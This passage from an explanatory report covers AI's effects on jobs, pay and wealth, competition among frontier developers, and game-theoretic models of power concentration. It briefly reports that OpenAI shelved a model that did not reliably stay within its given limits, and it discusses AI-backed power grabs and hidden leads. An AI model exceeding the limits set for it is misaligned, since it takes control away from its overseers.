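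Fairlie and Wu's result counts against a sudden collapse, but it is compatible with the gap in the ADP records. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a café is counted as underemployed rather than unemployed. The household survey also includes few recent graduates in any one occupation, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found it very noisy when they tried to use it for the same purpose. Fairlie and Wu did find some sign that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that allow remote work, which gives some support to Lambert and Schindler.

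The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* makes a related objection, that AI is probably not driving the rise in unemployment among young graduates over the past three years, because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less exposed to AI. This argument is weaker than it would be if the two groups didn't compete for jobs, since a graduate who takes a café job leaves one fewer for people without degrees.

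Workers without degrees may be the ones losing jobs exposed to AI. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, found that exposed occupations gained graduates but lost non-graduates and workers under 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also see a clear gap in occupations where few people have degrees, and there it extends to workers up to age 30.

Outside the United States, youth unemployment has risen since 2023 in eight of the world's eleven subregions, according to International Labour Organization figures in *The Capability Transfer*. The European Central Bank has also seen it rise in the euro area, but says the evidence isn't yet enough to attribute the rise to AI or to remote work.

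### Pay

The argument's first step concerns earning power, so pay matters as much as jobs. Among the ADP firms, base pay has changed almost identically in exposed and unexposed occupations, for both young and older workers. Starting pay for young recruits shows no clear relationship with exposure either. But base pay excludes bonuses, overtime and shares, which are largest in the most exposed jobs.

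The best study of pay so far is from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of who used AI tools to official earnings records and, according to Lambert and Schindler's summary, found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT came out. Actual use is a much better measure than an estimate of which occupations could use AI, and official records are more reliable than people's memories of what they earned. The study's main limitation is that two years is a short time, and models have improved a great deal since.

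Other estimates differ even on whether pay rose or fell. Azar and colleagues used résumés and job advertisements and found that average pay in exposed firms fell by 4.5 per cent and starting pay for junior positions by 6.3 per cent. Dominski and Lee found that real hourly earnings in exposed occupations rose by about 2.6 per cent for graduates and 3.1 per cent for people aged 30 to 49, with no clear change for those under 30. Azar's design relies on exposure, so its results could also partly reflect the effects of remote work.

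Among freelancers, who have no long contracts to protect them, changes in work and pay followed the arrival of AI much more closely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one online platform where, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs had fallen by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent. Related research found that demand for machine-learning programmers rose by 24 per cent. This is fairly good evidence that AI can lower pay for particular kinds of work, but freelance writers are a very small part of the middle class.

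### Richer owners without lost jobs

Share prices depend on the profits investors expect, so AI can make shareholders richer years before it replaces any workers. Based on Morgan Stanley's figures for share ownership, a 10 per cent rise in share prices adds about $5 trillion to the wealth of the top fifth of American earners, or about seven months of their pay. The bottom 40 per cent gain $170 billion, or about five weeks of their pay.

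This concentrates wealth only because rich people keep more of their wealth in shares. Suppose a country's total wealth is 100 and the richest 1 per cent own 30, of which 20 is shares. Everybody else owns 70, of which 17 is shares. If share prices rise by half, the richest own 40 out of 118.5, or about 34 per cent of the total, up from 30. A single boom can therefore make a substantial difference without anybody losing a job or taking a pay cut. But the change lasts only as long as share prices stay high. If competition between AI companies keeps profits as low as Goldstein and Salib think it might, investors have paid for profits that the companies will never make, and much of the gain will disappear.

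Ownership of private companies is even more unequal, because most people can't buy shares in them. If a company is worth $1 billion when its first backers invest and $300 billion when it lists on the stock market, the public can share only in its growth after the listing. Small investors could buy Anthropic shares when it listed in November 2026, but the gains from its earlier growth had gone to existing shareholders.

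Great concentration of wealth long predates AI, though AI may well have added to the fortunes at the top. Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, writes that wealth at the top is now far more concentrated than it was in the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century. He connects this with low taxes on capital and high incomes, weak antitrust enforcement, and cuts to programmes for ordinary people, and he dates the political shift behind it to the 1980s. He thinks AI would have done much less damage in the America of the 1950s, which was more equal and taxed the rich heavily. Most of the billionaires in Naudé's count weren't in technology, which also fits a cause older than AI.

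### What would show that AI is a main cause

The clearest sign would be the gap spreading to older workers. Employers are still adding experienced workers in exposed jobs. If AI replaced them too, hiring would fall, separations would rise, and people in their thirties and forties would start to leave exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California, which would be an early case of this if it holds up.

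Tracking junior hiring at firms that bring staff back to the office could largely settle whether remote work or AI caused its decline. If Lambert and Schindler are right that remote work is responsible, junior hiring should recover at these firms, but if AI is responsible, it shouldn't. Jobs that were never remote, such as bank teller and receptionist, provide a similar test.

Comparing firms would also help if researchers followed the workers afterwards. Firms that adopt AI may have been cutting junior staff anyway, and the young people those firms turn down may be hired by a competitor or a start-up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment in the jobs most exposed to AI fell furthest, by about 19 per cent, in the states where people use Claude most. That is consistent with an effect of AI, but those states differ from the others in many other ways.

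To show a squeeze on the middle class as a whole, Pew's middle-income tier would have to start shrinking again, with more people moving down than up. The effect on the tiers would also depend on which jobs people lost. About six in ten American office and administrative workers live in middle-income households, so job cuts there would push many families towards the lower tier. But if well-paid programmers and managers lost half their income, they might fall from the upper tier into the middle one, making the middle class look bigger.

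Evidence that AI is moving income from workers to owners would have to come from the national accounts. If this is happening, labour's share of income should fall fastest in the industries that use AI most, while their output keeps growing. The decline would also have to persist after a drop in AI share prices, because machines that do people's work would still produce income for their owners even if investors valued the companies less.

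## Is the lead of the top AI developers growing or shrinking?

The national accounts already show workers getting a smaller share of American income, a decline that Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr discussed on 12 November in his *Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality* (2026). Labour's share stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. It reached a record low of 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Some of the fall comes from changes in how statisticians divide income between labour and capital, but Barr said a downward trend remains after adjusting for them, and the past year's decline was particularly steep.

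The decline began in 2001, so AI can't have started it. Barr gave three explanations from earlier research: technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries dominated by fewer companies, and workers' weaker bargaining power. AI could add to the second if a few developers end up with most of the market.

Fed Governor Barr described two possible outcomes, without predicting either. If AI companies keep competing, their product could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", as Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) quotes him, and most people would share the gains. If a handful of companies win instead, a growing share of national income would go to their owners. Barr said "vigorous competition" had so far kept access to AI fairly broad, according to ANI's *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality*. But he also said the leaders' advantage "may prove to be unprecedented",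 as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market*.

He had explained that remark in a July speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), saying that computing has always favoured industry leaders but that AI is also a tool for developing better AI. He also warned that competition alone wouldn't reduce inequality, because labour and capital markets help determine who gets the gains.

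### Models, data centres, chips and capital

A lead can shrink in one part of the industry while it grows in another. Models are the most competitive part. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis with 58 points. Earlier that month, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and another Anthropic model had shared first place with 53. The Chinese company Xiaomi said its open-weight model MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3. The many releases of October and November may well have changed the order.

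Far fewer companies can afford to compete in data centres. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 per cent from 2025, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported. Anthropic's stock market listing raised about as much as these four planned to spend every six weeks, on average. But the largest AI data centre operating in September, Colossus 2, belongs to Elon Musk's xAI.

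Nvidia still clearly leads the chip market. Its revenue in the three months to 26 July was $96.2 billion, more than double that of a year earlier, and $89 billion of it came from data centres. That is about half of what the four big spenders planned to invest in an average quarter, although Nvidia has many other customers.

The capital that pays for all this belongs mostly to rich households. According to EconoTimes's report on Barr's speech, the richest 1 per cent of American households hold nearly $60 trillion, about a third of the country's wealth, and the richest 0.1 per cent hold a sixth. The share held by the 400 richest people rose from 3 per cent in 2022 to about 4 per cent, though Barr called this a rough estimate because it combines a Forbes list with the Federal Reserve's survey. Households between the middle and the top tenth own only 17 per cent of publicly traded shares.

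Estimates of wealth concentration depend on the data set. In the survey Barr used at Yale, the richest tenth hold nearly three quarters of American wealth, while in the Federal Reserve accounts he used in July, they hold 59 per cent. Comparing the two figures would wrongly suggest a huge change in four months.

### Seven weeks at the top

The best evidence that leads are short comes from Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many standard tests into one score. GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that by June 2026 the lead had changed 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Even the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

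These figures count models, not companies. If one company released a better model every seven weeks, the lead would change about seven times a year without any competitor getting ahead. The count also leaves out the size of each lead, so it doesn't distinguish companies that take turns being slightly ahead from companies that take turns being far ahead.

The economist Brad DeLong argues in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* that if the top model's lead on Epoch's index has really shrunk from 26 to 6 per cent, AI is no longer a winner-take-all market. He may be right about the market, but percentages on this index don't mean much because the scale is arbitrary. Epoch set it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. A model with 150 points is 6 per cent ahead of one with 141.5, but subtracting 100 from every score would make the same lead 20 per cent without changing anything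 about the models.

Time is a better measure of the lead. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best models available. A customer who can wait about four months can therefore run a model comparable to today's best on rented computers, without the leading developer's permission.

But the best models now improve more in four months than they used to. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that they improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards.

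| | At 8 points a year | At 15 points a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress in four months | 2.7 points | 5 points |
| Time needed to close a gap of 5 points | 7.5 months | 4 months |

Whether a follower's gap stayed the same through this change depends on whether it is measured in months or in points. A follower that stayed exactly four months behind would now be almost twice as far behind in points, while one that stayed 5 points behind would have cut its delay by almost half.

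The index may also overstate how capable some followers' models are because, as Epoch AI warns, developers can optimise their models for particular tests. If developers of open-weight models do this more than the leaders do, they are more than four months behind.

The falling cost of matching an older model, which Goldstein and Salib emphasise, limits what a leader can earn from its head start. Barr noted that some people think smaller models could meet most of many businesses' needs, Asianet Newsable reports. Customers who need the newest capabilities might still pay a lot for them. Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, said at Harvard in September 2026 that stronger models systematically got better terms when they negotiated with weaker ones, and that people didn't notice the imbalance, according to 赵, in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来*. Suppose two companies' AI agents negotiate how to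 split the profit on a thousand contracts, with $1 million of profit on each. If the better model gets 52 per cent instead of 50, its owner gains an extra $20 million. A lead of seven weeks could be worth paying for if many contracts came up in that time. However, McCrory works for a company that sells such models, and the weaker side could remove its disadvantage by buying the same model.

### Revenue and circular financing

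OpenAI and Anthropic probably have the highest revenues of any companies whose main business is developing AI models, but the latest figures are unaudited and come from unnamed sources. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearly $70 billion. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

Both figures project recent sales over a whole year. A company that sells $5 billion of services in August has annualised revenue of $60 billion, even if half its customers leave in September. OpenAI's figure warrants particular caution because a report six weeks earlier put it at a little over $40 billion. Now that Anthropic has listed its shares, it will have to publish audited accounts, which should make its claims easier to check.

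If the figures are roughly right, the revenue gap between OpenAI and Anthropic has almost closed. In February, Anthropic's annualised revenue was $14 billion, while OpenAI's had already passed $20 billion. Customers evidently switch, or at least give new business to a competitor. But both companies can now pay for training runs that smaller developers can't, so their lead over those developers may be growing while neither has a secure lead over the other.

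Some of the industry's revenue comes from its own investments. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales and the developer gets more compute, although no customer outside the industry has paid for anything. Nvidia announced a plan like this in September 2025. It would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI filled new data centres with Nvidia's systems.

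Circular financing, in which suppliers invest in the developers that buy from them, can be sound if the developers later earn enough from their own customers to justify the investment. While it continues, it strengthens the few developers that suppliers choose to back. But if demand disappoints, the suppliers lose sales and money on their investments at the same time. Spending on data centres is therefore good evidence of who will have the most compute next year, but much weaker evidence of who will still be ahead in ten years.

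Acquisitions could help the leaders stay ahead. Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. The largest seller of AI chips will then also own the site where developers find alternatives to the leading companies' models. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open, and it has a commercial reason to do so, because developers need chips to run open-weight models. That reason would be weaker if Nvidia started to earn more from its own models than from selling chips to other developers.

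### Models that few people can use

Epoch's index can rank only models that somebody has tested. If the leaders keep their best models to themselves for longer, the public ranking could look closer while the real gap grew. The real delay is

Real delay = public delay + leader's waiting time − follower's waiting time

where the waiting time is how long a developer keeps a finished model before releasing it. Suppose the leader finishes a model in January and releases it in July. A follower finishes an equally good one in November and releases it immediately. The public delay is four months, but the follower reached the same standard ten months after the leader. If the follower had also held its model back, for three months, then a public delay of four months would mean a real delay of seven.

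It is hard to find out how long the public waits for new models, but several have reached a few users long before their public release. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find security flaws in software by itself. The model had not been released to the public, but partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing were already using it to find and fix flaws. According to Epoch AI, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos.

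The timing suggests that the model caused much of the increase, though other AI systems were improving too. A head start of a few months was enough to find flaws that everyone else had missed. Those who found them disclosed them, so everyone who uses the software benefited. A government or criminal group with the same head start could have kept the flaws secret and exploited them.

Other developers have also held models back. Google gave only restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on 30 September. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests. In the same month, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, so competitors could read the results without being able to use the model.

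Not every month a company waits to release a model adds to its lead. A model that ignores its limits is also less useful to its developer, and competitors can catch up while the developer fixes it. A model earns nothing until customers can buy it, so companies with close competitors have a strong reason to release early. Long delays are most worrying if the developer uses the unreleased model heavily in its own research.

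### AI that helps to build AI

The large companies' spending hasn't yet given any one developer a lasting lead in models. AI-assisted research could change that through the feedback loop Korinek and Vipra describe, especially if the leaders keep their best models to themselves.

In September 2026, Anthropic published one of the few direct measurements of how much AI contributes to AI development. It reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, with people still supervising. Anthropic's own models did the rating, and no outsider has checked the figure. The company also found no sustained doubling in the pace of development.

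The two findings are compatible. Suppose Claude finished its 26 per cent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before. A project that used to take 100 days would take 74, so research would be 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly. It could have a larger effect by running experiments that nobody had time for, but those need chips, and people still have to decide which results to trust.

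Cunningham and co-authors concluded, also in September 2026, that AI doesn't yet speed up AI research enough for the feedback to sustain itself. Suppose a 10 per cent improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce another 6 per cent, which produces another 3.6 per cent, and so on. The improvements level off at a total of 25 per cent unless people find new ones. But if the first 10 per cent leads to another 11 per cent, and that leads to another 12.1 per cent, each round is bigger than the last and progress keeps speeding up by itself.

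Feedback can matter a lot even below that threshold. If a 10 per cent improvement led to a further 9.5 per cent, and each later gain shrank in the same proportion, the improvements would add up to 200 per cent. A developer slightly below the threshold could get much further ahead than one with weak feedback. The present evidence suggests that the leaders aren't close to the threshold, because feedback that strong should have produced a visible and lasting increase in Anthropic's pace, and none has appeared. But this evidence goes out of date quickly when a share of work rises from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months.

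Strong feedback wouldn't necessarily help one company more than the others. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all automated their research at the same time, they could stay close together while smaller developers fell behind, leaving a small group of powerful companies. One of them could pull away only if its feedback were stronger than its competitors', or if it started earlier and kept its methods secret.

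Differences in compute could make the feedback unequal. Suppose two developers have AI systems that do research equally well, and each system proposes 1,000 useful experiments a month. One developer has enough chips to run all of them and the other can run only 200, so the first gets five times as many results. The large companies' advantage in data centres could therefore turn into a lead in models, where competition has so far been close.

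### Readings that would favour each side

The measures below would be better evidence of whether the lead is growing than a single new benchmark record, which is weak evidence. They would be especially useful if several of them moved in the same direction for a year or longer.

| Measure | Would suggest a shrinking lead | Would suggest a growing lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First place on capability indexes | Different companies keep taking it | One company keeps replacing its own models |
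| Delay of open-weight models, about four months in May 2026 | It gets shorter, even as progress speeds up | It grows towards a year |
| Time between finishing and releasing a model | Weeks, with the full version on sale to everyone | Many months, with only weaker versions on sale |
| Developers' profits | Cheap models take customers and profit margins fall | The leaders' margins rise while competitors close or sell |
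| Ownership of compute | New cloud companies and chip makers gain market share | A few companies own a growing share |
| Pace of research | Smaller developers speed up as much as the leaders | One developer's pace doubles, stays doubled, and nobody matches it |

The last measure matters most, because a lasting difference in pace would eventually affect most of the others. A longer open-weight delay would be harder to interpret, since it might just mean that Chinese companies had stopped publishing their best models. High spending would be weak evidence by itself, because a company can spend more than its competitors and still fall behind.

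Outsiders can follow prices, revenue and public releases, but they mostly have to rely on the developers for waiting times and the pace of internal research. A company that was increasing its lead might not say so, for fear that its government or a rival state would intervene. The outside auditors that six companies promised to hire under the White House accord could check the waiting times and the pace of research if the companies let them see unreleased models and publish their findings.

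## When do a few powerful actors become one?

Even if the leading AI developers, or the states that command them, stay closely matched for decades, the group could still shrink to one through luck, force or agreement. Three mathematical models help show when that would happen. None was built for AI, so applying them here is conjecture. Two of them also assume that no higher authority protects property, so they fit rival states, or companies that have escaped their governments' control, better than today's companies, which can sue each other.

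### Fair bets that end with one owner

Two families who save equally and earn the same return keep the same ratio between their fortunes, as long as neither is luckier. Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition*, study the effect of luck in an economy where people trade in random pairs. Wealth changes hands only when one of the two traders misjudges the price. The amount is a fixed fraction of the poorer trader's wealth, and a fair coin decides who gets it.

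Suppose a woman with $100 trades with a man who has $900, and each trade is an even bet for 20 per cent of the poorer trader's money. If she wins and then loses, she goes from $100 to $120 to $96, and if she loses and then wins, she goes from $100 to $80 to $96. Two wins would leave her with $144 and two losses with $64. The four outcomes are equally likely and average $100, so the bets are fair, but three of the four leave her with less than she started with. As long as she is the poorer of the two, 17 wins and 17 losses cost her half her money.

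The man can survive a much longer run of losses because each one takes only a small part of his wealth. Boghosian and two co-authors had already proved that, without redistribution, one person eventually owns everything. That person needn't be cleverer than the others. With only two people and fair bets, someone who starts with a tenth of the wealth has a one in ten chance of ending up with all of it.

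The 2015 paper adds two forces that pull in opposite directions. Redistribution takes the same fraction of everyone's wealth and shares the proceeds equally, at a rate τ. The advantage of wealth, ζ, measures how much being richer improves a person's odds. It is zero between equals and grows with the gap. If ζ is no higher than τ, nobody in a large population holds a noticeable share of the total. If ζ is higher than τ, the richest person's share in the long run is

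1 − τ/ζ

| Redistribution (τ) | Advantage of wealth (ζ) | Richest person's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 75% |
| 0 | 0.4 | 100% |

Everyone else keeps the remainder, so one giant fortune can coexist with many ordinary ones. Whether this happens depends on how the richer person's advantage works. In an earlier version by Moukarzel and colleagues, the richer person's odds were better by the same amount however small the wealth gap was, and past the threshold the richest person took everything.

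AI could plausibly push both numbers in the giant's favour. ζ would rise if owners of better models get better terms in negotiations, as Anthropic's chief economist claims, and τ would fall if capital can escape taxes more easily. The last row of the table also implies that an owner rich enough to make the government stop redistributing would eventually own everything.

But "eventually" may be a very long time. If the stake is 1 per cent instead of 20, the poorer person's wealth halves only after almost 7,000 wins and as many losses. The model also has no production, births or deaths. Boghosian and colleagues think a Gini coefficient for wealth above 0.6 probably means a country has already crossed the threshold, unless it redistributes very little. By their figures, the vast majority of countries are between 0.6 and 0.8. Hardly any of them is ruled by its richest resident, so crossing the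 threshold isn't enough to make the richest person the ruler.

### Robbery among three

*Pillage and property* (2006), by the economist James Jordan, models wealth changing hands by force instead of luck. Any group can rob a weaker one at no cost and is certain to succeed. In the version where wealth is power, a group's strength is the total wealth of its members, so every robbery makes the robbers stronger. People who neither gain nor lose from a robbery stay out of it.

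The result for three actors depends on how they divide 100 units of wealth at the start.

| Starting division | What happens | Final division |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60, 20, 20 | The first is stronger than the other two together and robs both | 100, 0, 0 |
| 50, 30, 20 | The second robs the third, and the first has no reason to intervene | 50, 50, 0 |
| 33⅓ each | Any two rob the third and split the proceeds | 50, 50, 0 |
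| 50, 25, 25 | Nobody can make a robbery pay in the end | 50, 25, 25 |

The last row is the surprising one, because the actor with 50 is strong enough to rob either of the others. If it took 25 from the second actor, it would have 75 and could then rob the third. The third actor foresees this, so it helps defend the second. Together they have 50, which is just enough to stop the attack.

The strongest actor also can't win the third actor's help by offering it part of the loot. The strongest would want to keep some, which would take it above 50, and the third actor would be its next victim. The two weaker actors can't rob each other because they are equally strong, and they can't rob the strongest because together they are no stronger than it is.

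*Spatial Pillage Game* (Jung 2008) restates Jordan's result for any number of actors. The stable divisions are those in which each actor has either nothing or all, a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of the whole. "Stable" here means that no robbery leads directly from one of these divisions to another, and that from every other division some robbery leads to one of them. The only divisions completely safe from attack are those in which one actor has everything or two actors have half each. The other stable divisions last because potential robbers fear what would happen next.

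Jung then put the actors in different regions and let a group combine its strength only where its members gathered. With three actors, a division of 60, 20 and 20 can count as stable if the two weaker actors live apart. He finds this implausible, because the strongest could rob one and then travel to rob the other. Once he assumes that the actors can foresee a series of attacks, the stable divisions are the same as without distance. In this model, oceans and borders give weak actors no lasting protection unless they also make attacks costly.

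### Allies who would turn on each other

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006, published in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*), study a struggle in which actors eliminate each other instead of taking each other's wealth. Each actor has a fixed amount of power. A group with more than half the total can eliminate everyone else, but its members then face the same struggle among themselves, and earlier promises don't bind them. An actor therefore joins a group only if it expects to survive the next round. If several groups would hold together, the one with the least total power forms, because each member has a larger share of the power in it.

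Three actors with powers of 3, 4 and 5 can coexist. None has more than half of the total power. Any two could eliminate the third, but the stronger of the two would then have a majority and eliminate its ally. The weaker one would foresee this, so it would refuse to join.

If a fourth actor with a power of 10 joins them, it is by far the strongest, but the other three together hold 12 of the total 22, a majority. They eliminate the newcomer, which is safe because they already know that they can live together afterwards. The newcomer can't save itself by offering one of them an alliance, since it could eliminate any ally later. If it had a power of 13 instead, it would hold a majority of the total 25 and rule alone.

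A weak newcomer can do better than a strong one. If the fourth actor has a power of only 2, it can join the actors with 3 and 4. Together they have 9 of the total 14, and none of them has a majority within the group. They eliminate the actor with 5, which would have survived without the newcomer.

When all the actors are nearly equal but no two groups tie exactly, the stable numbers of actors are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, where each number is double the previous one plus one. Two actors can't coexist because the slightly stronger one wins, but three can. If there are four, five or six, some group of three has a majority and is safe once the others are gone. With seven, no group of three has a majority, and any group of four, five or six would break up, so all seven stay.

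| Nearly equal actors at the start | Actors left at the end |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 to 6 | 3 |
| 7 to 14 | 7 |
| 15 to 30 | 15 |

In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, five families who share a country are unsafe even if none can beat the other four, because three of them can get rid of the other two. The process stops at three, so Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin expect three-person juntas to be more common than two-person ones.

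The two models of force give different results for pairs. In Jordan's model, two actors with half the power each are safe, but in Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's, a pair almost always ends with one ruler. This is because Jordan's robbers can divide their loot so that both end up with exactly half, whereas actors in the other model can't transfer power. Both transferable and non-transferable power matter in AI. Two allies can divide money and chips quite precisely, but not skilled engineers or a loyal army.

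### Whether anyone has a majority

In both models of force, an actor with more than half of all power is a hegemon and ends up as the only power. Being the strongest doesn't protect an actor with less than half, and can lead to its elimination. Being stronger than all rivals combined therefore matters much more than being stronger than each one separately.

AI could give one actor a majority without any growth in its economy, if loyal machines replaced soldiers and officials who might desert. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, describe how dictators put political loyalists in jobs that require competence, because they value survival over good administration. A ruler with capable and obedient AI wouldn't have to choose between loyalty and competence. The actor with 5 could be such a ruler, and the actors with 4 and 3 could be generals. If machines loyal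 to the ruler replaced half of each general's soldiers, the generals would have 3.5 between them, and the ruler would have a majority even without counting the machines.

AI could also strengthen actors who are weak now. Vincent and colleagues want journalists, researchers and other producers of information to bargain collectively over the use of their work in AI systems, so that market power has several lasting centres. Such a group might tip the balance between larger actors, as the newcomer with 2 does, but only if those actors need its data.

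None of the models includes a way to combine chips, money and missiles into a single measure of power. A company with 60 per cent of the world's compute wouldn't have 60 per cent of the power if a government could cut off its electricity, and a poor state with nuclear missiles may be impossible to eliminate. A lead in AI is therefore weak evidence that an actor is close to having a majority of the power.

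### How costly and how certain an attack is

In Jordan's model, robbery always succeeds and uses up no resources, so even a tiny advantage is decisive. An actor with 51 units of wealth takes everything from an actor with 49. In reality, war destroys part of what the winner wanted, and the stronger side sometimes loses.

A simple condition captures both. Let s be the share of all wealth that an actor has now, p its chance of winning, and d the fraction of wealth that a war would destroy. If the winner takes whatever is left and the loser gets nothing, attacking pays on average only if

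p(1 − d) > s

The results for an actor with 60 per cent of the wealth are

| Chance of winning | Wealth destroyed | Expected share after an attack | Does attacking pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 20% | 48% | No |
| 95% | 20% | 76% | Yes |
| 95% | 50% | 47.5% | No |

In the first row, the actor's chance of winning equals its share of wealth, so the prospect of even a little destruction from war is enough to keep the peace. This is one reason unequal powers can coexist for a long time. Peace is at risk when a modest advantage in resources makes victory nearly certain.

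AI might do that if the better system usually won, for example by finding weaknesses in the other side's networks before it could repair them. It could also reduce the destruction, because disabling a rival's machines does less damage than bombing its cities. But AI that was better at defending than attacking would lower p and make a group of several actors more durable. If attackers needed 90 per cent of all power to win, four of five equal actors would have only 80 per cent and couldn't eliminate the fifth.

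### How fast power shifts

The stable divisions in Jordan's model are fragile. If three actors have 50, 25 and 25, and the largest grows by 3 per cent in a year while the others grow by 2, the largest ends up with 50.2 per cent of the total and can rob both of the others. *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009) calls the balance "typically too delicate" to support every efficient division of wealth. In practice, costs and uncertainty let a balance survive a small lead, but only until the lead grows too large.

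The newcomer has a power of 10, and its three opponents have 12 together. They can eliminate it as long as its power is below 12. If it grows by 5 per cent a year while their power stays the same, they have almost four years to notice the problem, agree on a plan and act. If it doubles every year, they have about three months. Superexponential growth would keep shortening the time available.

Fast growth can take an actor from the point where the others have most reason to attack it to the point where none of them can. Actors that are falling behind have the same motive for preventive war as declining states, so the leader has good reason to hide its strength until it has a majority. Neither force-based model includes this concealment, because both assume that every actor knows exactly how strong the others are. In practice, the others may miss their chance to attack because they underestimate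 the leader, or attack an actor that was no threat because they overestimate it.

### Promises between powerful actors

The group of 3, 4 and 5 survives because its members can't trust each other. If the 3 and the 4 could make a binding promise to leave each other alone, they could safely eliminate the 5. Likewise, the 10 could promise the 3 a permanent alliance, and together they would have 13 of the 22. Enforceable promises between some of the actors can therefore make the group smaller. Such promises preserve the whole group only if all the actors join before any of them makes a separate deal.

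A lack of trust can also hold down output, even when nobody fights. The 2009 paper on pillage games considers owners who could increase total output by handing some of their wealth to somebody else. Both sides could gain if the recipient compensated the owners, but the owners block the transfer because it may leave them too weak to demand payment. A company might refuse to rent half its chips to a more efficient rival for the same reason if no court could make the rival pay.

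People who help a leader into power have a similar problem, because they can't be sure of their reward afterwards. *Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) focuses on this problem and relates it to other work that treats institutions as a solution. Actors can sometimes solve the problem without any existing law. *The Emergence of Enforcement*, by Anderlini, Felli and Piccione, studies agents who have only raw power and who lose something themselves when they take each other's property. The temptation to take can prevent any cooperation between two agents, but among three or more, enforcement can emerge from raw power alone.

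AI might make promises easier to keep. AI inspectors could examine a rival's data centre and report only whether it complied with a treaty. Two rulers could jointly build the systems that run their weapons and make them refuse any order to attack the other. Rulers can't prove what they will want in ten years, but they might be able to hand the decision to a machine whose instructions the other side has read.

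Each of these ideas requires people to know what an AI system will do, and they can't learn that just by reading a trained model's instructions. A signatory might also secretly build a second system that isn't designed to follow the treaty. Whatever enforces the treaty must be able to overcome any signatory that breaks it. If the enforcer can overcome all the signatories together and nobody can switch it off, the world has a single highest authority, even though each signatory still owns what it owned before.

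Weaker forms of enforcement avoid this. Each signatory could, for example, give the others a way to shut down some of its data centres. A signatory that broke the agreement could then lose the use of those data centres, but nobody would have to create an authority above all the signatories.

### Merging by contract

Powerful actors who could trust an agreement completely might merge. If three owners each earn 100 a year and spend 30 of it guarding against the other two, a merger saves them a combined 90 a year. Normally they wouldn't dare, because whoever commanded the combined forces could rob the other two. AI forces that obeyed only orders approved by all three would remove that obstacle. Everyone else would then face one power that could prevent any challenge, even though it had no single ruler.

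Whether the merged body stays merged depends on how it makes decisions. The obvious arrangement is to give each owner votes in proportion to wealth, as companies do with shares. *Majority rule with dollar voting* (Jordan, 2003) analyses a game in which any group with more than half the wealth can take everything. Three equal owners who adopted this rule would still face the robbery game within their own organisation, because any two could vote to take the third's share.

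Requiring a majority of all wealth protects some divisions that were unstable before. With shares of 50, 30 and 20, the second owner can no longer rob the third alone, because that would take more than 50. It would need help from the first owner, who would want a share in return and would then have more than half, enough to take the rest. Divisions in which one owner has exactly half are therefore stable under this rule. So are equal divisions among two, four, eight or any other power of two, but an equal division among three is still unstable.

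The three oligarchs could protect themselves by requiring unanimous consent for any change in ownership. If the AI systems that commanded their forces also refused to carry out a change without all three signatures, the oligarchy could survive inside a single world power. But the same rule would let any one of the three block a change that the other two, or everybody else in the world, badly wanted.

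## What makes concentrated power last or break?

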